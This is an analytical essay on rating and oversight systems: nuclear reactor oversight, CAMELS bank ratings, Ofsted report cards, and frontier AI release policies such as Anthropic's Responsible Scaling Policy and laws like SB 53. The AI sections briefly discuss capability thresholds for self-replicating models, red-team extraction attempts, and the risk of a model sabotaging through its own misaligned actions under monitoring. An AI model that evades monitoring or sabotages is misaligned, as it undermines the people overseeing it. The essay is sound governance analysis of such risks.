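The NRC strengthened this part of the system in 2006, after a serious failure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The plant's indicators had been Green, but in 2002 workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

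Several rules make the colours harder to game. If an indicator turns White and recovers before inspectors have examined the problem, the NRC opens a "parallel" finding that keeps the plant in its column until they have done so. An operator can appeal against the colour of an inspection finding, but the finding counts until NRC staff confirm a change in writing. To be fair to the operator, the NRC avoids double-counting an indicator and a finding that have the same cause.

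Senior officials can override the usual response to a plant, but they can't change the plant's column in the matrix. If the matrix calls for too much or too little action, a regional office can ask the agency's top manager to approve a deviation. The NRC must publish the request and the reasons for it, so readers can see what the rule required and what the officials decided. Investors couldn't see this when analysts adjusted credit ratings before 2008.

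### The 2026 changes to reactor oversight

In January 2026, the NRC's commissioners approved two changes to the matrix (*Staff Requirements*, 2026). The changes appear in the agency's manual from May.

| Results in one area of performance | Old column | New column |
|---|---|---|
| One White finding, identified by the operator | 2 | 1 |
| One White finding, identified by the NRC | 2 | 2 |
| Three White findings, identified by the NRC | 3 | 2 |
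| One Yellow finding | 3 | 3 |

The first row gives operators a reason to look for their own faults. NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025) argues that this will encourage them to fix safety equipment before they need it. American nursing homes had the opposite incentive when they reported their residents' falls. Inspectors must still check the repairs, but this takes less effort than before. NRC staff also expect disputes about who found a fault first. They estimate that about 20% of White findings from 2015 to 2024 would have qualified, though old inspection reports don't always show which ones.

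The third row caused more disagreement. No plant had reached Column 3 by accumulating White results since 2015, which NRC staff cited as a reason to drop the rule. They acknowledged that a plant with persistent problems might then stay in Column 2 for too long. Crowell voted against the change, arguing in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045* that the same record could mean the rule was working. If operators had been trying hard to avoid a third White result, ending the rule would give them less reason to do so. The record can't settle this because it doesn't show what operators would have done without the rule.

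Both rules are crude. Suppose a plant has three faults that each add five in a million to the yearly chance of core damage. Each is White, but together they add 15 in a million, which is above the threshold for Yellow, so the new rule is too lenient on this plant. If three faults at another plant add two in a million each, the total is only six in a million, which is still White, so the old rule was too harsh on that plant. The NRC could add up the estimates instead, but this would work only for faults that existed at the same time and didn't make one another worse. Many findings about security or emergency planning have no such estimate.

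The commissioners also simplified how inspectors classify the causes of their findings. Inspectors used to choose among 23 "cross-cutting aspects", such as specific weaknesses in training or teamwork. Several could fit the same event, and inspectors and operators spent more effort choosing when a plant was close to the number of findings that would draw attention. Inspectors now choose among three broad areas: human performance, how the plant finds and fixes problems, and whether staff feel free to raise concerns. A plant with 20 findings in the first area in a year, or 12 in the second, gets a warning.

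Three categories should produce more rater agreement than 23, but operators learn less from them about what to fix. NRC staff defend the change with data from 2015 onwards, when plants reached the warning level 12 times for a broad area and 6 times for a specific aspect. These data show that the broad categories produce more warnings, but not that the extra warnings are correct.

A rating also can't distinguish between plants that all get the top mark. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* lists 90 of the 95 reactors in the top category for 2025. NRC staff had planned to write better indicators, but dropped the idea after the industry said the staff already had access to enough plant data, and turned to reducing inspections instead. They also recommended ending the separate inspection that checks operators' indicator data, because it had rarely found anything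 serious, and moving its important parts into other inspections.

In March 2026, the commissioners voted to shrink the inspection programme. Together with related changes, some of them still proposals at the time, this would cut routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. A typical site with two reactors would go from about 2,000 hours a year to about 1,250.

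There is good evidence that the plants have become safer. Emergency shutdowns since 2020 have been about half as frequent as in the system's first five years, and events that could have led to serious accidents have fallen by about 60% since 2000. The trend in minor findings is harder to interpret. From 2015 to 2020, the number that inspectors identified fell much faster than the number of faults that became obvious on their own. This was partly because the NRC had retrained inspectors on what was worth recording, after its regions had differed widely on this. The agency changed the screening rules again in May 2026, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) describes, so findings from before and after that date will be difficult to compare.

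If plants are safer, inspections may be part of the reason, so better safety doesn't by itself justify fewer inspections. One NRC employee told CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, "We have found stuff the plants did not find". The NRC's staff accept that they can't calculate exactly how many hours of inspection are enough. The agency is also phasing out the simulated terrorist attacks it uses to test each plant's guards every three years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) criticises that decision. These exercises come closer than any indicator to measuring whether the guards could stop an attack.

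### Banks: a composite that isn't an average

American bank examiners give each bank a CAMELS rating, named after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (whether the bank can pay out cash when customers want it) and sensitivity to market risk, such as a rise in interest rates. Examiners rate each component from 1 (best) to 5. For most components, they start from financial ratios, then judge whether those ratios are adequate for the bank's risks. The management rating depends mostly on their opinion of how well the bank's leaders understand and control those risks.

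Examiners then give the bank a composite rating, also from 1 to 5. Under a policy that federal regulators adopted in 1996, examiners can give more weight to the components that matter most at that bank, and they give management special consideration, rather than averaging the component ratings. A bank with a 3 for management and a 2 for everything else has an average of about 2.2, but its composite could be a 2 or a 3. A composite of 3 can restrict a bank's expansion and raise its deposit insurance premiums. The ratings are confidential, so customers and investors can't use or check them.

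The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 provides evidence for both sides of the argument about judgement. The Federal Reserve's review found that supervisors had recognised the bank's weak management seven months earlier, in August 2022, when they lowered its management and composite ratings to 3. But they still rated its liquidity as satisfactory, and depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day. Supervisors were also planning to lower the rating for market risk, but the bank failed first. The review concluded that they had been too slow to make the bank fix the problems they already knew about.

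Banks fail more often than reactors, so researchers can test bank ratings against outcomes. Rebel Cole and Jeffery Gunther reported in 1998 that a statistical model using banks' published accounts usually predicted failure better than an examiner's rating once the rating was more than about six months old. This suggests examiners' judgements are useful but go out of date quickly, so a regulator could use a model to decide which banks to examine again.

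Ratings also depend on who gives them. Federal and state examiners take turns rating many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, which allows a fair comparison. In 2014, Sumit Agarwal and colleagues found that federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. Since both groups rated the same banks, at least one must have been too strict or too lenient.

Critics of CAMELS want it to give management less weight. They argue that examiners can punish a financially sound bank for poor paperwork and that the bank can hardly prove them wrong. The same question of how much governance should count arises in the separate system that the Federal Reserve uses for large firms. In June 2025, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, pointed out that two-thirds of the largest banking firms had unsatisfactory ratings under that system, although most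 met expectations for capital and liquidity.

The Federal Reserve changed that system in November 2025. It rates large firms on capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. A firm with one mildly deficient rating used to lose its "well managed" status but can now keep it. Michael Barr, a member of the Federal Reserve's board, objected that a firm with a significant weakness could count as well managed.

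Two other regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), proposed a change in October 2025 that would affect CAMELS more directly. They would reserve formal criticism mainly for violations of the law and practices that could materially harm a bank's finances. They also expected to lower a composite rating to 3 or worse only when a bank had received such a criticism or an enforcement action. The proposal would limit how much an examiner's general dislike of a bank's management could affect its rating. Opponents can reply that bad management often comes before bad financial results, as it did at Silicon Valley Bank. Whether examiners could catch such a case under the proposal depends on how early they may decide that a practice could cause material harm.

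### Schools: from one word to a report card

Ofsted, which inspects schools in England, used to give each state school one of four overall grades: outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. Inspectors looked at exam results and attendance figures, but they spent most of each inspection watching lessons, reading pupils' work and talking to people. The grade could determine whether parents chose a school and whether its head kept the job.

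Ofsted also used a kind of floor. If inspectors decided that a school didn't keep children safe, they would normally rate its leadership inadequate, which made the overall grade inadequate too. In November 2022 they inspected Caversham Primary School in Reading and rated it good for education, behaviour, personal development and early years, but inadequate for leadership because of faults in how it safeguarded children. Its published overall grade would drop from outstanding to inadequate. Its head, Ruth Perry, killed herself before the report came out, and a coroner ruled that the inspection had contributed to her death. When inspectors returned the following summer, they rated the school good.

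Even former chief inspectors disagreed about the overall grades. Amanda Spielman defended them because parents found them easy to understand and the government used them to decide when to intervene in a school. Michael Wilshaw, her predecessor, changed his mind and said they gave parents too little information. The government abolished the grades for state schools in September 2024.

Since November 2025, Ofsted has published report cards instead. Inspectors grade six areas in every school: inclusion; curriculum and teaching; achievement; attendance and behaviour; personal development and well-being; and leadership and governance. They also grade early years and the sixth form where a school has them. The five grades are urgent improvement, needs attention, expected standard, strong standard and exceptional. For safeguarding, inspectors record only whether the school meets the standard.

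The report card separates results that the old grade combined. A school like Caversham could now show parents good work in most areas alongside a failure on safeguarding. That failure can still put the school into a formal category of concern, and newspapers can still turn the grades into a league table.

Ofsted has also changed how inspectors choose a grade. Under the old "best fit" method, they picked the grade whose description matched a school most closely. Under the new "secure fit" method, a school must normally meet every standard listed for a grade to get it. This makes each grade more like a checklist, although inspectors still judge whether the school meets each standard. It also means that adding standards to a grade makes it harder to reach.

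In a YouGov survey for Ofsted, about two-thirds of parents preferred the new cards to the old reports, but school leaders' unions objected that inspectors can't reliably place a school on a five-point scale in so many areas during a short visit. Before the launch, Sinéad McBrearty, the head of a charity for teachers' well-being, concluded in an independent assessment commissioned by Ofsted that the reform didn't reduce the pressure on heads to get good grades.

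The unions' doubts about reliability are reasonable, but the evidence comes from the old system. In 2017, Ofsted sent two inspectors to the same schools to decide independently whether each school was still good or needed a longer inspection. They agreed about 22 of 24 schools, but high agreement was likely anyway because they had only two options and most schools were likely to pass. Later research by Christian Bokhove, John Jerrim and Sam Sims found that Ofsted's permanent inspectors graded schools more harshly than its freelance inspectors did, even after accounting for differences between the schools. Under the new system, inspectors choose among five grades in at least six areas, so two inspectors have many more opportunities to disagree.

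### Floors, separate grades, appeals and triggers

Floors work best when a strength in one area can't make up for a weakness in another. It makes sense for Euro NCAP to require a minimum score for protection, because good brakes don't help someone whose car has already crashed. Cochrane's reviewers similarly judge a clinical trial by its worst source of bias. But a floor turns a small error near the cut-off into a large change in the result. Euro NCAP reduces this problem by allowing a few points to move between stages. Ofsted's old safeguarding rule had no such margin, and parents could learn little from the single overall grade about how serious the failure was or how quickly the school could correct it.

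Separate grades help readers who have different needs, but a regulator still has to decide what to do. The NRC decides by a public rule, set out in its matrix. Bank examiners decide when they choose a composite rating, and outsiders can't see their reasons. Ofsted avoided publicly weighing a school's teaching against its leadership by dropping the overall grade, but parents choosing a school now have to weigh the two themselves.

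Appeals are more useful when an independent person can change the result. American banks can appeal their ratings, but for years they have had to do so within the agency that rated them. In July 2025, the FDIC proposed a separate appeals office staffed by people with experience in banking or supervision. In England, the outside service that reviews complaints about Ofsted can examine how Ofsted handled them but can't overturn an inspector's judgement. The NRC counts a finding while it is under appeal, so operators can't buy time by appealing. However, an operator with a good case faces extra inspections until it wins.

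Using indicators to trigger judgement saves experts' time. The NRC doesn't need to fully assess safety culture at 90 plants with good results and can concentrate on the few with bad ones. But this fails when the indicators miss a problem, as they did at Davis-Besse. A regulator can reduce this risk by sending experts to a few randomly chosen plants with perfect scores to look for problems the indicators missed.

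## Scores that decide a model's release or a company's legal compliance

American regulators can apply one set of colour thresholds to 95 reactors, year after year. Far fewer companies build frontier AI models, and the models change every few months, so a rule about releasing them gets much less use before it goes out of date. *Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) explains why this matters by comparing two ways of writing a law. A rule specifies what the law requires before anyone acts, as a speed limit does. A standard, in Kaplow's sense, is a broad command, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", and a court decides what it requires after the driver has acted.

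An item on an indicator checklist is a rule in Kaplow's sense, and an evaluative criterion is a standard. Because a safety standard can take either form, "open standard" is a clearer name for the second type.

Rules typically cost more to create, while open standards cost more to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them later. Let R and S be the costs of writing the rule and the open standard, and r and s the costs of applying each to one case. Over n cases, the rule is cheaper if

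R + nr < S + ns, or n > (R − S) ÷ (s − r).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule for releasing models takes 200 days of expert work to write and one day to apply to each model, while an open standard takes 20 days to write and ten to apply. The rule takes less work overall only if it is applied to more than 20 models. If companies release 12 such models a year, the rule has to last more than about 20 months to save work.

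| Life of the rule | Cases | Days of work with the rule | Days of work with the open standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 12 | 212 | 140 |
| Ten years | 120 | 320 | 1,220 |

Rules for frontier AI have so far gone out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's safety framework as of July 2026, is the ninth version since September 2023 and the fifth in 2026. In October 2024, Anthropic added a threshold for models that can speed up AI research, and it has since redefined or clarified that threshold four times.

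This calculation leaves out some advantages of rules. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to obey a law if they can easily work out how it applies to their plans. A developer that knows exactly which safeguard it will need can start building it a year before the model is ready. A rule that takes each person an hour to apply also saves a great deal of work if thousands of customers, employees and journalists want to know whether a company has kept its word, even if the rule covers only a dozen models.

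A rule can also get particular cases wrong, forbidding harmless conduct or allowing something dangerous. But Kaplow separates when a law gets its content from how detailed it is, so a regulator who finds a rule too crude could write a more detailed one without leaving the decision to a judge.

### Capability thresholds and safety cases

Most safety frameworks began with rule-like threshold commitments, in which a developer promises to put a named safeguard in place before going further with any model that shows a certain measured capability. Anthropic's first policy, for example, treated a model as a possible danger if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. The tasks represented skills a model would need to copy itself and survive without human help.

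A test like this gives a definite answer, but chance can affect the result. Suppose a model tries five such tasks once each and its results are independent. A model that can do only 30% of all such tasks would still pass three or more of the five about one time in six, and a model that can do 70% would pass fewer than three just as often. Using more tasks would reduce this error, but the tasks might still not resemble the danger, and the testers might still not get the best performance out of the model.

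The alternative is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. The developer starts with a claim, splits it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and gives evidence for each. Anthropic currently recommends this kind of argument for models that could significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It recommends that the developer make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause such harm, either by using the product or by stealing the model's weights.

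This argument would need two branches. One would show that the company restricts what the model will do, or quickly detects misuse, and that users can't reliably get around these measures. The evidence might include tests in which hired attackers try to extract forbidden answers. The other branch would show that opportunistic thieves are unlikely to get the model's weights, perhaps because the company centrally controls the software its staff install. A developer could choose quite different measures and still make the case.

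A reviewer then has to decide how strong the argument is, and an argument built from plausible claims can be weaker than it looks. If a case depends on four claims and each is 95% likely to be true, independently of the others, the chance that all four are true is 81% (0.95⁴). The developer also usually writes the case, chooses the evidence and wants to release the model. A threshold gives the developer less opportunity to persuade the reviewer, provided that somebody else can repeat the test.

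### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's policy has moved from the first approach towards the second. The original version grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It required ASL-2 for the models of the time and the stricter ASL-3 for more dangerous ones. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about what models at those levels could do.

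This partly worked. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) reports that it developed better classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and answers, because it had to meet ASL-3. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Within months of the first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. Anthropic is judging its own policy, but the safeguards exist, and its engineers had something definite to build because the requirement was fixed.

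Anthropic began moving away from fixed rules well before 2026. Version 2.0, in October 2024, replaced prespecified tests with an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic explained that tests chosen in advance might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed often. The table shows the main changes in that version and the later rewrite.

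| Question | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has the model reached a threshold? | Run the tests named in the policy | Argue from all the evidence (2024) |
| How hard should testers push the model? | Use 1% of the computing power that went into training | Match the effort expected of real attackers (2024) |
| How much margin should tests leave for bigger models? | A sixfold buffer | An informal estimate (2024) |
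| What safeguards will a more capable model need? | A list of controls for the next level | Whatever supports a strong argument (2026) |
| What if the safeguards aren't ready? | Pause | Decide case by case, with a duty to delay in a few situations (2026) |

Anthropic's record of its own breaches shows what fixed rules can catch. Its log of policy changes lists four shortfalls from the policy's first year (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test without updating the policy, which was arguably a breach, though the policy's wording was unclear. Some tests omitted basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

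Anyone could have found the first breach by checking the dates, but it probably mattered least. The third could have made a dangerous model look safe, but only someone who knew how to test models would have noticed it. Anthropic thought all four breaches posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of compliance. It extended the three-month interval to six months, arguing that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. Critics asked why a company that had learned more about the risks in a year needed more flexibility rather than less.

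### Judging Claude Opus 4.6

By early 2026, Anthropic's tests were no longer enough to determine whether a model had crossed AI R&D-4, a threshold in the policy then in force. The threshold was for a model that could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to write an affirmative case identifying the main risks from a model that pursued the wrong goals and explaining how it had reduced them.

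In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document on testing published with the model, Anthropic explains how it decided that the model had not crossed the threshold. Scores below Anthropic's cutoffs on automated tasks would have made the decision easy, but the model had roughly reached those cutoffs. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of its own staff. None of the 16 participants thought that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

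Those staff knew the job and had used the model, so their opinion was relevant evidence. But they worked for the company that wanted to release it, and outsiders couldn't repeat the survey the way they could repeat a test. Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out that a model had reached the threshold was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage, as though the model might have crossed the threshold. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised to do this for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. The report rated the risk that Opus 4.6 would contribute to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions as very low but not negligible. Anthropic's staff chose this wording by weighing what the model could do, how it tended to behave and how closely people monitored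 it, rather than by applying a formula to the test scores.

There was a similar problem with biology. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high, because making a weapon also takes practical laboratory skill. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial with human participants, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It says it added the safeguards as a precaution, but that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies to do the same.

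### Version 3.0 and the Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect two weeks after the decision on Opus 4.6 and replaced the threshold that had been so hard to rule out. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company had publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 changed that basic promise by separating what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The "strong arguments" belong to the second group, so Anthropic aims to make them but doesn't promise to in all circumstances.

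Anthropic gives several reasons. If it paused alone, less careful developers could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the safeguards it had planned for later levels might be impossible for a single company. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have made the higher levels easy to meet, but this would have defeated their purpose.

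Incentives are another reason. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company argued its old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. Campbell warned about this kind of pressure on indicators.

Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the public can use and some that only staff use. For each threat, the report must describe the evidence about what the models can do and how they behave, the safeguards and how well they work, and the risk that remains. It must also assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks anyway, it must also compare itself with them and describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

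Internal experts write the first draft of the report, and other staff look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. If an argument about rivals' risks plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

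Many fixed rules remain, but they mostly govern procedure. A report can't be more than 30 days out of date when it is published. At least 200 employees must receive it unredacted, and the public version must acknowledge each redaction. Roughly once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed the main procedures. That check focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a company with a badly mistaken risk assessment could pass it.

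External reviewers see an almost complete report and have 30 days to comment publicly on whether its information is sufficient, whether its reasoning is sound and where they disagree. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their revenue and reputation shouldn't depend entirely on companies like it. But Anthropic must arrange a review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. In February 2026, the company said none of its models required a review yet, though it was running pilots.

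"Highly capable" refers to the rewritten threshold for automating AI research, which is still partly numerical. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, so progress is ninefold (3 × 3). Doubling the speed would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

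Even with these figures, someone has to judge how fast progress would have been without AI, and whether the trend will continue. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be met if progress stayed constant only because AI was making up for a slowdown elsewhere. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### Why critics want firmer thresholds

The change drew strong criticism. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous. In a second post, thezvi says Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on for important decisions, and describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle.

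Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, think dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A company that breaks such a promise invites public scrutiny and perhaps intervention by a regulator. They doubt a company would face the same reaction if it admitted to a high risk in a Risk Report while defending the release. They also worry that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

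The old promise was less firm than it sounded. The first policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless and clearly bad actor was close to causing a catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic would probably never have paused, which is partly why the change worries them less than it worries others. But they add that many people took the promise as binding and that Anthropic didn't correct them.

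They came to see the update more favourably after studying it. Anthropic could have kept the promise and either fallen behind or used the exception, but using the exception would have tempted it to understate the risk it was adding. They prefer what Anthropic did, which was to drop the promise openly and publish more. Existing safeguards stayed in place, and no other frontier company explained its decision to proceed in such a structured way. Their main remaining complaint is that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

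That complaint is the best argument for measurable thresholds. An outsider can show that a company tested a model three days late, or released it without a named safeguard after it passed a named test. Nobody can show in the same way that an argument is not "strong"; a critic and the chief executive can only disagree about it. The remaining promises to delay have the same weakness. One applies only if Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, and the company expects that it often won't have enough information to tell whether such a promise applies.

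Restoring the old thresholds wouldn't remove the ambiguity that Anthropic found in biology and AI research, though. A fixed threshold could still be used more modestly, to determine when someone outside the company must examine the argument. It could then be set well below the level of real danger, because a false alarm would lead to a review rather than a pause. Anthropic would also have less reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed it. The company's current trigger is instead set high, at a model that could automate its research.

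Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment. It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are adequate. If governments do this through national regulation, Anthropic wants them to use similar standards of evidence.

### What laws and management standards require

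Existing laws only partly do this. They use rules to decide who they cover and when a company must report something, but mostly let the company make the first judgement of how much risk is acceptable.

The clearest example of a legal rule is a threshold on the computing power used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would exceed only the European threshold. Training records can show whether a model exceeds a threshold, but two models trained with equal computing power may differ greatly in what they can do.

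The duties that follow are of three kinds, and the table gives one of each. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. SB 53 makes large frontier developers publish a safety framework and follow it. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and a company can hire an accredited body to certify that it complies.

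| Source | Duty that a rule can check | Duty that needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure within two days of learning of it | Determine whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable before release |
| California's SB 53 | Report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it | Avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
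| ISO/IEC 42001 | Carry out internal audits at planned intervals | Keep the management system adequate and effective |

Even the first column depends on some judgement, because a company has to recognise an incident as critical before it can apply the 15-day limit. SB 53 helps by attaching numbers to catastrophic risk, which covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's own policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, and a separate compliance document deals with the statutory definitions, so a lawyer checking compliance and a reader wondering whether Anthropic's models are safe may need different documents.

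SB 53 also lets each developer write the framework it must follow. A regulator can hold a company to a precise promise more easily than to a vague one, so a cautious lawyer has some reason to prefer "may" to "will". Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's Risk Reports seem broadly consistent with what companies are expected to report under SB 53 and the European code. That overlap could help a regulator find a false statement, but not decide how much risk is too much.

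An ISO certificate is also easy to misread because it covers how an organisation manages AI, such as who is responsible for risks and how managers review them. A company could hold one and still release a dangerous model, provided its procedures met the standard. A buyer can still learn from the certificate that someone outside the company has looked at those procedures.

### Audits and how much they assure

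Other proposals deal with who checks the company. Illinois' SB 315 concerns annual audits. It is easy to check whether an audit took place, but judging whether the auditor was thorough enough takes another expert. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state designate private bodies to certify developers. Checking whether a developer has a certificate is also easy, but the body that grants it must judge the developer's precautions. A certified developer could use the certificate in its defence if sued for harm, so if developers could choose among the bodies and paid their fees, the bodies would face the same temptation to be lenient as the credit rating agencies.

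California's AB 1405, also introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. Checking whether an auditor has enrolled is easier than deciding whether it has misbehaved. A public list of auditors would help a buyer confirm an auditor's identity, but it wouldn't show whether the auditor understands frontier models.

A reader of an audit also needs to know how much the auditor could see. In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to describe this access and the confidence an audit can provide. At the lowest level, outsiders do some testing with limited access, much as they do today. The highest level would provide enough confidence to support an international treaty, under which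 countries would have to rely on audits of companies they had no other reason to trust.

These levels measure how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe the company is. An auditor with deep access could be very confident that a company's safeguards are poor, while a favourable opinion based only on public documents could mean little. A regulator might accept a low level of assurance for a model with modest capabilities but require a higher one for a model that could help to make a weapon.

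Someone would still have to choose the assurance level for each type of model, either by a fixed rule or by case-by-case judgement. A rule that tied the level to computing power would be easy to enforce but could miss a small, dangerous model. A regulator judging each case could respond to such a model, but the developer wouldn't know how much access to prepare for until the regulator had decided.
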